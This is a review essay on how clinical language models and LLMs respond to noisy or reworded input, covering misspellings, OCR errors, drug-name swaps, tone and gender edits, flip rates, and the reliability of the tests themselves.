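In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) wrote seven operations that alter letters and nine that alter words. They tested three models pretrained on MIMIC notes (ClinicalBERT, ClinicalXLNet and ClinicalELMo) on four tasks: marking patients, treatments and outcomes in trial abstracts; classifying how a medical problem relates to a treatment or test; deciding whether one sentence follows from another; and scoring how similar two sentences are.

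The table shows the average drop in score for half of the operations, across the 12 combinations of model and task, when each text contained at most one change. All scores are out of 100, but the averages are only a rough guide because the tasks use different measures (F1, accuracy and correlation).

| Operation | Example | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | "seizure" to "sezure" | 5.8 |
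| Swap two neighbouring letters | "severe" to "seveer" | 6.0 |
| Hit a neighbouring key | "metastasis" to "metastasos" | 5.8 |
| Change upper or lower case | "nasal" to "NASAL" | 6.0 |
| Use a common misspelling | "regular" to "regluar" | 8.1 |
| Abbreviate a phrase | "shortness of breath" to "SOB" | 7.5 |
| Expand an abbreviation | "GI" to "gastrointestinal" | 5.2 |
| Remove a word | "acutely short of breath" to "short of breath" | 5.7 |

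Depending on the model and task, one letter change lowered scores by 4.1 to 8.9 points, and one word change by 5.1 to 9.1. Four letter changes lowered scores by 9.1 to 13.1 points, and four word changes by 10.6 to 15.3, so the first change accounted for much of the drop. Even capital letters, which doctors routinely use in notes, lowered scores by 6 points.

Altering letters hurt ClinicalELMo least, lowering its score by 5.0 points on average, compared with 6.3 for ClinicalBERT and 6.9 for ClinicalXLNet. Moradi and colleagues suggest that this is because ClinicalELMo builds each word from its characters. BERT instead splits an unfamiliar word into known pieces, and a misspelling can produce pieces unrelated to the original word.

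Common misspellings were the most damaging letter-level change both here and in a companion study of general text, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021). Random letter changes may therefore underestimate the effect of real errors. *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) reports much larger losses for biomedical BERT models: 43.1% of the original score for keyboard errors, 34.3% for swapped letters and 30.8% for synonyms. Results like these are hard to compare because each study alters a different number of words.

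### Negation is a different test

Moradi and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to word-level noise than to letter-level noise (7.1 versus 6.1 points on average). But their word-level noise includes negation, which turns "She subsequently developed hypotension" into "She subsequently did not develop hypotension". Their synonym list also contains words that merely occur in similar contexts. One substitution changes the meaning by replacing "tolerate procedure" with "tolerate therapy".

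The researchers knew that these two operations, along with removing and reordering words, could change the meaning. They checked the results by hand, corrected the labels and discarded unintelligible texts until they had 200 cases for each operation in each data set. The scoring is therefore fair, but a negated sentence with a corrected label is a directional expectation test. Averaging its results with those of misspelling tests mixes cases where a model ignores a change in meaning with cases where it reacts to a harmless misspelling.

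In the published scores, the five word-level operations that normally preserve meaning (abbreviating, expanding, repeating a word, and changing a verb's number or tense) lower performance by 6.0 points on average, about the same as altering letters. Negation, reordering and synonyms lower it by about 9.4 points. The greater sensitivity to word-level noise therefore comes from the operations that can change what the text means.

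Ten people with medical training also judged 50 altered texts. By majority vote, 87% of the texts from the safer operations were understandable and had kept their meaning. For removal, negation, reordering and synonyms, 30% met that standard, and another 40% no longer made sense. Using these four operations without a manual check would therefore produce many test cases with a wrong label or no clear answer.

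### How noisy real records are

In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, Sarwar, Jimeno Yepes and Cavedon (2025) estimated that about 8% of the words in notes from 26 Australian aged-care homes were faulty. Staff had written "tioleted" for "toileted", "conti nue" for "continue" and "hwr" for "however". The estimate is rough because the researchers counted errors with an LLM, Mixtral, which was right about only 63% of the notes in a hand-corrected sample and sometimes mistook medical terms for errors.

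Sarwar and colleagues then added misspellings and missing spaces to MIMIC notes and used older methods, such as logistic regression, to predict deaths. Performance held up while fewer than 10% of the words were faulty and declined above that. In the aged-care notes, just under 10% of the words were faulty.

An error in a drug name can matter more than ten in ordinary words, but an average error rate doesn't show which words are affected. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lu, McConeghy and colleagues, 2026) reports finding "Zorfan" for the anti-nausea drug Zofran and "morphin sulfate" for morphine sulfate in nursing-home records. Dictionary-based spell-checkers are a poor safeguard because they also flag correctly spelled names of new drugs.

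Scanned documents contain other errors. The usual measure is the character error rate:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and N is the number of characters in the correct text. A low character error rate can still leave many words wrong. In *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025), the text-recognition system GOT-OCR 2.0 got 10.1% of characters and 39.5% of words wrong in 60 noisy ultrasound reports. The gap arose mainly because the system dropped or added spaces, which a reader can often correct.

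Newer multimodal LLMs read the page as an image, and their mistakes can look like clean text. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 497 errors on scanned copies of one behavioural questionnaire. Poor scans caused 23.9% of them, and misread marks, such as a 3 read as a 4, caused 19.5%. A classifier that receives the 4 has no indication of the error, and a test with simulated typing errors would not reveal this problem.

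### LLMs under heavy noise

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a biomedical encoder. All three classified the sentiment of tweets and the type of disease in medical abstracts. GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. The researchers added typing errors, replaced words with homophones (words that sound alike, such as "disease" and "decease") or removed words, each at three levels.

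They sorted the results into four bins according to the change relative to the original score:

- **increase:** any improvement
- **stable:** a drop of less than 5%
- **decrease:** a drop of 5% to 50%
- **catastrophic:** a score below half the original

Performance improved in 38 of 270 conditions, was stable in 113, decreased in 104 and collapsed in 15, so it was stable or better in 151 (56%). If the original score is 80, for example, 77 counts as stable, while both 75 and 41 count as a decrease.

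The figure of 270 overstates the amount of evidence because it counts each experiment once for every score the researchers calculated, four for classification and three for question answering. There were 72 separate experiments. Joshi and colleagues also give a breakdown with this smaller total:

| Noise | Increase | Stable | Decrease | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
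| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The share that stayed stable or improved is still 56%, but only 7% improved, compared with 14% of the 270. All four collapses came from removing words.

These noise levels are very high. Typing errors and removed words were tested at 10%, 30% and 50%, and homophones at 10%, 20% and 30%. The percentages count all the words in a sentence, but only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are changed. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a ten-word sentence has five such words, and the 10% setting alters one of them. The 50% setting would therefore remove all five, and nobody could classify what was left. The high noise levels make the robustness to typing errors more impressive, but a collapse after removing half the words is hardly a fault in the model.

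In the count of 270, GPT accounts for 12 of the 15 collapses and BlueBERT for none. This doesn't necessarily make BlueBERT safer. The prompts asked for a short justification, or a statement that the LLM had none, so GPT may sometimes have left a damaged text unlabelled, which would lower its score. An encoder such as BlueBERT assigns a category to every text, but for a damaged patient record, giving no label could well be the better response.

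Noise can also raise a score. One test abstract is about gallbladder cancer, and the data set classes it as a digestive disease. An LLM answered "neoplasm" (tumour), which counted as wrong, but it gave the expected answer when noise damaged words like "carcinoma" and "cancer". The abstract fits both categories, and the noise hid the evidence for "neoplasm", so the change didn't reflect better understanding of the text. Some of the other increases are probably chance, since one more correct answer among 1,000 test texts is enough to count as an increase.

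### Misspelled key terms in colonoscopy reports

Lighter noise is more realistic for a hospital system. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) built a tool that recommends when patients should return after bowel polyp removal. The LLM Phi-4 extracts details such as the number, size and diagnosis of the polyps from colonoscopy and laboratory reports, and ordinary code then applies the British guidelines. The recommendations were correct for 96 of 100 procedures at one NHS trust and 93 of 100 at another.

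For the noise test, the researchers added one to five errors to each report by swapping, deleting or inserting letters, splitting words or changing case. They deliberately corrupted "polyp", "adenoma" and "dysplasia", since a tool that failed to recognise these words would be useless. F1 fell only modestly. Extraction of the diagnosis, specimen type and number of containers remained stable, while extraction of sizes was the most sensitive to errors.

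This pattern makes sense because words have redundancy that numbers lack. A model can recover "adenoma" from "adenmoa" because no other word fits, but if "12 mm" loses its first digit, the result is "2 mm", which is also a possible size. The guidelines use size to decide whether a polyp is advanced, so this error could change when the patient returns.

The evidence on key terms is limited, because the design guaranteed only one corruption of each term per noisy test set of 100 procedures. Five errors are also few, affecting under 2% of the words in a 300-word report, well below the rate in the aged-care notes. Zecevic and colleagues left out synonyms on purpose, arguing that they are rare in these reports and that "adenoma" has no exact equivalent. That is sensible for pathology, but it wouldn't suit patients' messages, where the same medicine may appear as "Tylenol" or "acetaminophen".

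### Brand and generic drug names

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested pairs of generic and brand names. They began with 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a US drug vocabulary. Many automatic swaps were wrong, for instance when the brand was a skin cream and the question described an injection. After several rounds of review, the researchers had 525 pairs and a data set called RABBITS. It contains 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions, with each generic name replaced by a brand name.

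| Model | Original accuracy | With brand names | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.6 |

GPT-4o's drop is a net loss of 21 questions out of 726. The average drop across models was about 4 points. Some medically fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B lost 14 or 15 points, twice as much as the original model, even though they topped a public ranking of medical LLMs.

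The larger models matched brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, so ignorance of the names doesn't explain the drop. Gallifant and colleagues suspect memorisation, having found that 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones overlap with Dolma, a large public collection of training text. If memorised wording made models fragile, however, scores should have fallen more on MedQA, but they fell less, with Llama 3 70B losing 2.4 points on MedQA and 11.5 on MedMCQA. Models may recognise a memorised question despite a changed name, in which case contamination would hide the weakness.

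Brand names are also much rarer in training data. In Dolma, the median generic name occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Generic names also contain clues about the type of drug, because the World Health Organization standardises their endings. For example, "-cillin" marks a type of antibiotic.

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how far LLMs rely on these endings. They compared a real name such as "ampicillin" with an invented stem plus the real ending ("dimicillin") and with a wholly invented word ("dimiglimto"). If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct definition, then

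affix score = (p(dimicillin) − p(dimiglimto)) / (p(ampicillin) − p(dimiglimto))

averaged over ten invented variants. A score near 1 means that the ending alone accounts for almost everything the model appears to know about the drug. In multiple-choice tests of Qwen2.5-7B on 653 drugs, the ending was the main source for 206 and the full name for 157. For 250 drugs, the model didn't reliably tell the real name from an invented one. Larger models, including Gemini 3 Flash, also tended to choose the definition implied by the ending when the drug did not exist.

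Relying on endings probably helps a model handle a typing error early in a generic name. But Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attribute one drug's properties to another with the same ending. Recognizing a word as some kind of antibiotic may be enough for a classifier that only decides whether a post reports an ADE, but a monitoring system that counts reports for each drug has to identify the specific drug.

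### Which noise still matters, and for which models

Ordinary misspellings still matter for encoders. Single changes caused the performance drops that Moradi and colleagues measured, and drug-safety researchers still use encoders. Anyone who deploys one on patients' posts or hurriedly typed notes should test it on text with the same rate of typing errors.

Testing with misspellings is less necessary for large LLMs. In *BioPulse-QA*, Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about drug labels, trials and guidelines, with and without minor misspellings. The F1 scores of GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed by at most 0.01. The score of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 0.57 to 0.51 on trials and from 0.84 to 0.79 on guidelines. Rewording the questions had larger effects than misspellings did.

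*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models on general tasks and found that typos noticeably reduced the performance of large models as well as small ones. Adding more examples to the prompt didn't help. This is relevant to hospitals that run open models on their own computers for privacy. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies and probably handle misspellings at least as well as GPT-4o did.

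Better language skills help less when noise destroys information. No model can reliably restore a missing "not", a lost digit or a misread score on a form if the rest of the record gives no clue. Tests of LLMs should therefore concentrate on numbers, missing words, scanned pages and drug names, and check whether the model flags unclear text.

Abbreviations can also be ambiguous. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and readers can tell which only from context. The abbreviations in Moradi and colleagues' examples, such as "SOB", are easier to interpret. Bhattarai and colleagues describe a test that shortens terms like "blood pressure" to "BP" but report no results for it, so there is little evidence on how well current LLMs handle the harder cases.

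## Do large language models give the same answer when a case is reworded?

Published tests have mostly found that rewording a medical case changes between 5% and 17% of an LLM's answers. Nearly all of these tests used small models or ones that newer models now outperform. Some of the changes would have happened without the rewording, because an LLM can give different answers to identical text.

### Variation when the case stays the same

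A fine-tuned encoder normally gives the same text the same label every time. An LLM usually picks each word of its answer at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is:

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the model's score for word i, and T is the temperature. When T is close to 0, the model almost always picks the word with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it picks lower-scoring words more often.

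LLM outputs can vary between identical runs even at a temperature of 0. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of identical runs at that setting, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%, though many such differences would be in phrasing only. Some newer models don't let testers set the temperature. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting in the experiments for *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026). Higher temperatures can make decisions much less consistent. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which compared repeated runs of LLM agents that place medical orders, raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.7 increased the disagreement between pairs of runs from 8% to 29% for a Qwen model and from 33% to 78% for a Llama model.

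A model's average score can stay nearly the same while its individual answers change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In *LiveClin* (2026), the accuracy of several Gemini and Claude models had a standard deviation of at most 0.35 percentage points over three identical runs. But in *ALLMTS* (2026), an LLM with web search assigned more than one urgency category to 13 of 50 patient scenarios over ten identical runs.

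Random variation is easy to mistake for sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a case on 90% of runs, whatever the wording. A tester who runs two wordings once each will get different answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Using the majority answer from three runs of each wording reduces this to about 5%. To find the effect of the wording, the tester also has to rerun the original text and see how often the answer changes.

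A large language model's answers can also vary with the wording of the instructions in its prompt, which encoders don't have. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a non-medical purpose, to label whether the tasks in a job were exposed to automation. It reworded the instructions in three ways without changing any category or threshold, and only 84% to 89% of the labels matched the original ones.

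Changing how many answers the instructions allow can matter more. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) told 16 models that an exam question could have more than one correct answer, whereas the usual prompt says it has only one. The median score fell from 86% to 80%, and three models (Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3) lost over 35%.

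### Medical students and LLMs on the same cases

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared how wording affects LLMs and people. They turned 200 cases into 800 texts. Half of the cases contain patient messages from a cancer data set and a Reddit forum. Each of these has five versions: the original, one with the patient's gender swapped, one with the gender removed, one in an uncertain tone ("kind of", "maybe") and one in a "colourful" tone ("wow", "really"). The other half are exam and dermatology cases, each in three formats: the original, a conversation between two AI agents playing doctor and patient, and a summary of what the AI patient said.

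GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they need a resource such as a test or a referral. Each model answered each question three times at a temperature of 0.7. Three of 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians, also answered each question, and no student read two versions of the same case.

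The LLMs were far more cautious than the students, who recommended managing at home about 37% more often. Gourabathina and colleagues also concluded that gender and tone influence LLMs more than people. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text (a) predicts the answer to the altered one (b):

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Mutual information is a poor measure of stability when one answer is much more common than the other. A reader who always answers "no" scores 0, even though the answer never changes. With natural logarithms, a model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and never changes its answer scores about 0.10, while a student who recommends it in 40% of cases and changes one answer in ten scores about 0.35. The LLMs in MedPerturb recommended home care in almost no cases and further resources in almost all of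 them, so their low scores could reflect consistently cautious recommendations rather than instability.

Yang and colleagues found a second problem when they reanalysed MedPerturb. They compared each gender or tone edit with a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the text. They used several measures, including ones that detect a shift in the model's probabilities when its answer stays the same. The gender or tone edit had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only 5 of 120 tests, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold.

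In Yang and colleagues' experiment with 919 exam cases, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase of a single sentence. The models seem sensitive to rewording in general, not especially to gender. This is still a fault for a hospital that wants consistent answers, but the remedy is different from the one for gender bias.

The format changes had the opposite result, shifting the students' answers more than the LLMs'. When students read the summaries, they recommended home care over 30% more often and further resources about 20% less often than with the original cases. The LLMs' average recommendations barely changed. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the AI-written versions may have left out or played down important details, or that LLMs are better than people at interpreting text from other LLMs. If details were missing, the students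 were right to change their answers, and the LLMs should have changed theirs too.

### Physicians and LLMs

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, had ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Three of them gave answers for each of 2,454 texts. The full set has 6,232 texts based on 1,954 cases, and five LLMs answered the same three questions about them. Each model ran three times and its majority answer counted, which removes much of the random variation. The correct answer was the majority view of the three physicians who read the original case.

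GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and the edits are much lighter than those in MedPerturb. The colourful tone adds an occasional intensifier, as in "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", and the uncertain tone adds a few phrases like "I think" or "a bit". A word filter excluded cases about pregnancy, prostate cancer and other sex-specific conditions from the gender edits.

On the original cases, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 10.1 points lower on the texts with a colourful tone, but this exaggerates the effect of tone. Only cases with a patient's message were reworded for tone, whereas the 91.7% also covers exam cases, which may be easier. The physicians were also less accurate on the colourful texts when deciding whether to order tests or referrals, at 84.5% against 92.1% on the originals. Either the cases with a patient's message are harder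 or the tone affected the physicians as well.

The researchers therefore ran a stricter comparison, matching each altered text with its original and keeping only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for both. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four kinds of edit. The accuracy on original texts covers all cases and all three decisions.

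| Reader | Accuracy on original texts | Change, visits | Change, tests and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The researchers selected cases where the physicians' answers barely changed, so the physicians' near-zero change isn't evidence that they are more stable. This selection discards edits that may have changed the medical picture, which makes the drops for Qwen and DeepSeek on the remaining texts difficult to justify. MedGemma hardly changed, but it was also the least accurate model, and always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84% to 85%.

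The gender edits on all cases are better evidence of the physicians' stability, since they lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any of the three decisions. Even this drop may have little to do with wording, because the physicians who read an original case helped determine its correct answer, while other physicians read the altered versions. If each physician were independently right 90% of the time, they would agree with a majority that included them in 91% of cases, but with a majority of three others in only about 88%, which alone would lower accuracy by three points.

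Swapping the gender lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on visits from 96.4% to 89.6%, and removing it lowered accuracy to 88.1%. The similar drops again suggest a general sensitivity to rewriting, but *Sense and Sensitivity* includes no plain paraphrases for comparison. The errors were often recommendations of unnecessary care. Most of the models made such recommendations more often than the physicians did, and altering the text often made this worse.

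### What a human comparison can settle

An invariance test assumes that the answer should stay the same when a case is reworded, which isn't obvious for many rewordings of a patient's message. A patient who is unsure whether the pain is in the chest gives the doctor slightly different information from one who is certain. If experienced physicians change their recommendation after such an edit, the tester shouldn't count the same change by an LLM as a failure.

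Human judgments are an unreliable baseline, however, because the students in MedPerturb often disagreed with each other about the same text. Their Fleiss' kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The LLMs agreed with each other somewhat more, although that may only reflect a shared tendency to recommend care. Neither study had the same person judge the same text twice, so it is unknown how often a physician's answer would change with no edit at all. The LLMs had three runs each, and a fair human baseline would need similar repetition, perhaps several weeks apart so that the physicians forget the cases.

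### Checking that a rewording keeps its meaning

Testers can also verify the rewordings before using them. Alkaeed and colleagues did so for the ten kinds of rewording in their study. They started with 100 exam questions from MedQA and 100 from a collection called DiagnosisQA, which gave 2,000 rewordings, and put them through three checks:

1. Three language models judged whether each text followed logically from the other. A rewording passed if at least two of the three gave a probability of 0.85 or more in both directions and found little sign of contradiction. This left 1,776.
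2. Two LLMs, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, judged whether the diagnosis, drugs, symptoms, findings and context were all unchanged. They rejected 23.
3. A clinician reviewed all 1,776 without seeing the LLMs' verdicts, then looked again at the 23 rejections and restored 8. This left 1,761.

The first check has to work in both directions because "the patient has a severe headache" implies "the patient has a headache", but not the reverse. A check in one direction could pass a rewording that dropped "severe". Many earlier studies instead used a similarity score between the two texts, which Alkaeed and colleagues consider inadequate for medicine. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar because they share most of their words.

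The procedure is more careful than in most studies, but only one clinician reviewed the rewordings, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The first check also removed 224 rewordings, far more than the other two, and the clinician saw only those that had passed it. Some of the 224 probably meant the same as the original but used very different words. If so, the remaining rewordings vary less than real patients' messages do, and the flip rates are too low.

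### Flip rates and worst cases for 16 small models

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted to medicine. They took the letter from A to E that each model gave the highest probability as its answer, rather than having the model write one. This involves no random choice, so a changed answer must be due to the changed text.

The table compares seven general models with their closest medical counterparts. In each cell, the general model's figure comes first. "Worst case" is the share of questions for which at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct.

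| Models | DiagnosisQA, flip rate | DiagnosisQA, worst case | MedQA, flip rate | MedQA, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MedQwen2.5 | 13%, 14% | 25%, 26% | 11%, 14% | 15%, 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MedQwen2.5 | 13%, 13% | 30%, 30% | 17%, 17% | 36%, 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedLLaMA 3.2 | 8%, 10% | 25%, 30% | 13%, 15% | 33%, 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MedQwen2.5 | 11%, 10% | 30%, 30% | 7%, 13% | 18%, 32% |
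| Mistral 7B, BioMistral | 16%, 14% | 28%, 34% | 15%, 14% | 27%, 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedLLaMA 3 | 7%, 9% | 20%, 24% | 12%, 16% | 26%, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 Biomedical | 10%, 9% | 28%, 18% | 12%, 15–16% | 32%, 37% |

With up to ten rewordings per question, the worst-case figures are much higher than the flip rates. Llama 3.1 8B changed only 7% of its answers on DiagnosisQA, but for one question in five, at least one rewording changed whether its answer was right.

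A model can have a low worst-case figure and still perform poorly, because consistently wrong answers also count as stable. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the lowest figure on MedQA, 15%, but answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Random guessing among the five options would get 20% right.

Medical fine-tuning didn't reliably make the models more stable. The medical version's flip rate was higher in 9 of the 14 comparisons and lower in 5. The only statistically significant difference was on MedQA, where MedQwen2.5 7B changed about five percentage points more of its answers than Qwen2.5 7B (p = 0.02). Alkaeed and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and 14 independent tests would produce at least one such result by luck about half the time. With only about 100 questions per data set, the study could also have missed a modest benefit or harm.

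Compressing a model can affect its flip rate as much as medical training can. Alkaeed and colleagues stored the models' weights at 4-bit precision in their main experiment to save memory. When they repeated the test at 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on DiagnosisQA fell from 7% to 3%, and its worst-case figure fell from 20% to 12%. They describe the overall effect of compression as small, and for several models it was, but a hospital that compresses a model to fit its own computers should test the compressed version.

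Rephrasing the question itself was among the most disruptive changes, as was replacing clinical terms with everyday language, especially on MedQA. Expanding abbreviations and switching between active and passive sentences had less effect. The effect of everyday language is a concern for classifiers that read patients' messages, since patients rarely write in clinical terms.

The models' own confidence did little to help identify unstable answers. Averaged over the questions, it changed by only 4 to 9 percentage points between wordings and was weakly related to the flip rate. Qwen2.5 3B had an average confidence of 90% on MedQA but was right 40% of the time. A system that sent only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore miss many of the answers that depend on wording.

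### Wordings chosen to cause an error

Pan and colleagues found much higher failure rates by searching for failures. For each model, they took 100 exam questions that it had answered correctly and had an attacker LLM alter them over up to five rounds. The attacker saw the model's replies and could use any of six kinds of change, alone or combined. The median model ended up answering 94% of the questions incorrectly. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most resistant, at 69%.

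This result doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording causes errors, because an attacker that succeeded in only 40% of rounds would overturn 92% of the answers within five rounds. Several of the changes also do more than reword the case. One inverts the question, for example by asking which treatment is not appropriate, so the correct answer changes. Others add a misleading hint or a physiologically impossible value. These are reasonable tests, but a model that fails them may still give the same answer when a case is only paraphrased.

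In another experiment, Pan and colleagues took 415 scenarios they had chosen or written to expose bias and changed the patient's social identity, way of speaking or emotional tone. The identity labels included ethnicity, housing and income, and the ways of speaking included limited English, slang and rudeness. Each type of rewrite changed about 24% of the recommendations on average. Adding one sentence designed to trigger a reasoning bias, such as an appeal to authority, changed 81%. The attacker again picked the version most likely to change the answer, so differences among ordinary patients would probably change fewer than 24% of recommendations.

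Most of these tests are in English. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages, using 28,800 samples across a range of safety topics. Its consistency test adds a risk factor to a case, such as a family history of a disease, and then cancels it in the question. The model should respond as it does to the original case.

Ghosh and colleagues measured consistency by how similar the two written answers were, with higher scores meaning more similar. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.781 in widely used languages such as English and Spanish and 0.743 in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.648 and 0.540. All 13 models did worse in the second group of languages, but it is hard to say how much worse in practice, because a similarity score doesn't show how often the medical advice changed. As Alkaeed and colleagues note, two answers can share most of their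 words and give opposite advice. The similarity measure may also be less reliable in languages with little training data. Ghosh and colleagues scored responses to misspellings, irrelevant text and mixed languages in the same way, so those results have the same limitation.

### Newer models

Most of the numbers above come from small or superseded models. MedPerturb used GPT-4 and Llama 3, the most capable model in *Sense and Sensitivity* was GPT-4o, and no model in Alkaeed and colleagues' study had more than 8 billion parameters. Those small models also had to answer without the step-by-step reasoning that current models use. Pan and colleagues tested stronger reasoning models, including o3, but all date from 2025 or earlier.

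Models have become much more capable since then. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which doesn't test rewording, GPT-4o-mini reached the correct diagnosis in 51.4% of 333 tasks, GPT-6 Astra in 87.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 90.7%. A model with the knowledge to answer an exam question is less likely to get it wrong when the wording changes, so flip rates on such questions have probably fallen. It is less clear whether they have fallen for triage, where physicians disagree and many cases are close to the line between two decisions.

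The few results for more recent models are mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max under several kinds of narrative pressure. All four had a flip rate of 5.1% when judging which problem was more urgent. But in 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement that the other three kept. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's performance score by 39% and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by about 40%, so a finding about tone in one model may not apply to another.

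*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models from 2026: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers chose cheap models because companies are more likely to build symptom checkers with them. Each model answered 30 times for each of seven descriptions of the patient, which is enough to separate a consistent effect from random variation. But all 630 answers concern the same symptoms, two weeks of headache with blurred vision and nausea, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate for other complaints.

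There appears to be no published test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 on reworded clinical cases that someone has checked to confirm the meaning is unchanged. Such a test would need repeated runs, because newer models' results also vary between identical runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models support clinical claims with exact quotations. Over three identical rounds, one score ranged from 37.1 to 43.4 for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6 to 81.3 for GPT-5.4.

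## When is a failed test the fault of the test?

When a model fails a templated or perturbed case, the model may be wrong, the expected answer may be wrong, or an edit may have changed what the text means. Testers can check for most of these problems with little effort. A suite with thousands of cases but only a handful of sentence patterns is harder to fix, and its failure rates are much less certain than a reader would expect from the number of cases.

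### Awkward sentences

Automatically filling template slots produces some sentences that nobody would write. MacPhail and colleagues give the example "After taking cymbalta, I had weight gain", where a patient would write "I gained weight". Their templates need a short noun phrase, so they filtered the reactions from patients' forum posts, and only 36.5% of the distinct reactions passed. The filter removed "gained 18 pound" because it isn't a noun phrase, and "heartburn" because the software mislabeled its part of speech.

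Awkward phrases alone don't explain most of the failures. The same 15 reactions and 5 drug names appear in the sentences that give no times and in those that give one time, yet BioRedditBERT recognised 48% of the ADEs in the first set and 90% in the second. The rest of the sentence must account for most of that difference. A breakdown by reaction would show how much the phrases matter, since "Insomnia" fits nearly every template and "Incredible sweet tooth" fits few.

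### Disputed labels

Some labels in the test of temporal order are disputable because annotators counted a symptom only if the patient connected it with the drug. They applied this rule to both the training tweets and the forum posts that supplied the reactions.

A template repeats any such mistake in every case it generates. The 900 ADE cases without times come from 12 templates with 75 fill-ins each, so one wrongly labeled template can move the pass rate by 8 percentage points. But the labels are also quick to check, because each template needs only one. MacPhail and colleagues wrote 99 basic templates, and three people could label all of them in an afternoon. Testers could then report results separately for the templates on which the three disagreed. Ordinary test sets also contain disputed labels, but they are scattered over many unrelated sentences.

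### Words that give away the answer

If a model used the word "problem" to recognise the complaints in the beneficial-effect test, its passes there would mean little. Its failures would still count as failures, because a cue that makes complaints easier to recognise can't explain why both models also labelled nearly all the welcome effects "ADE".

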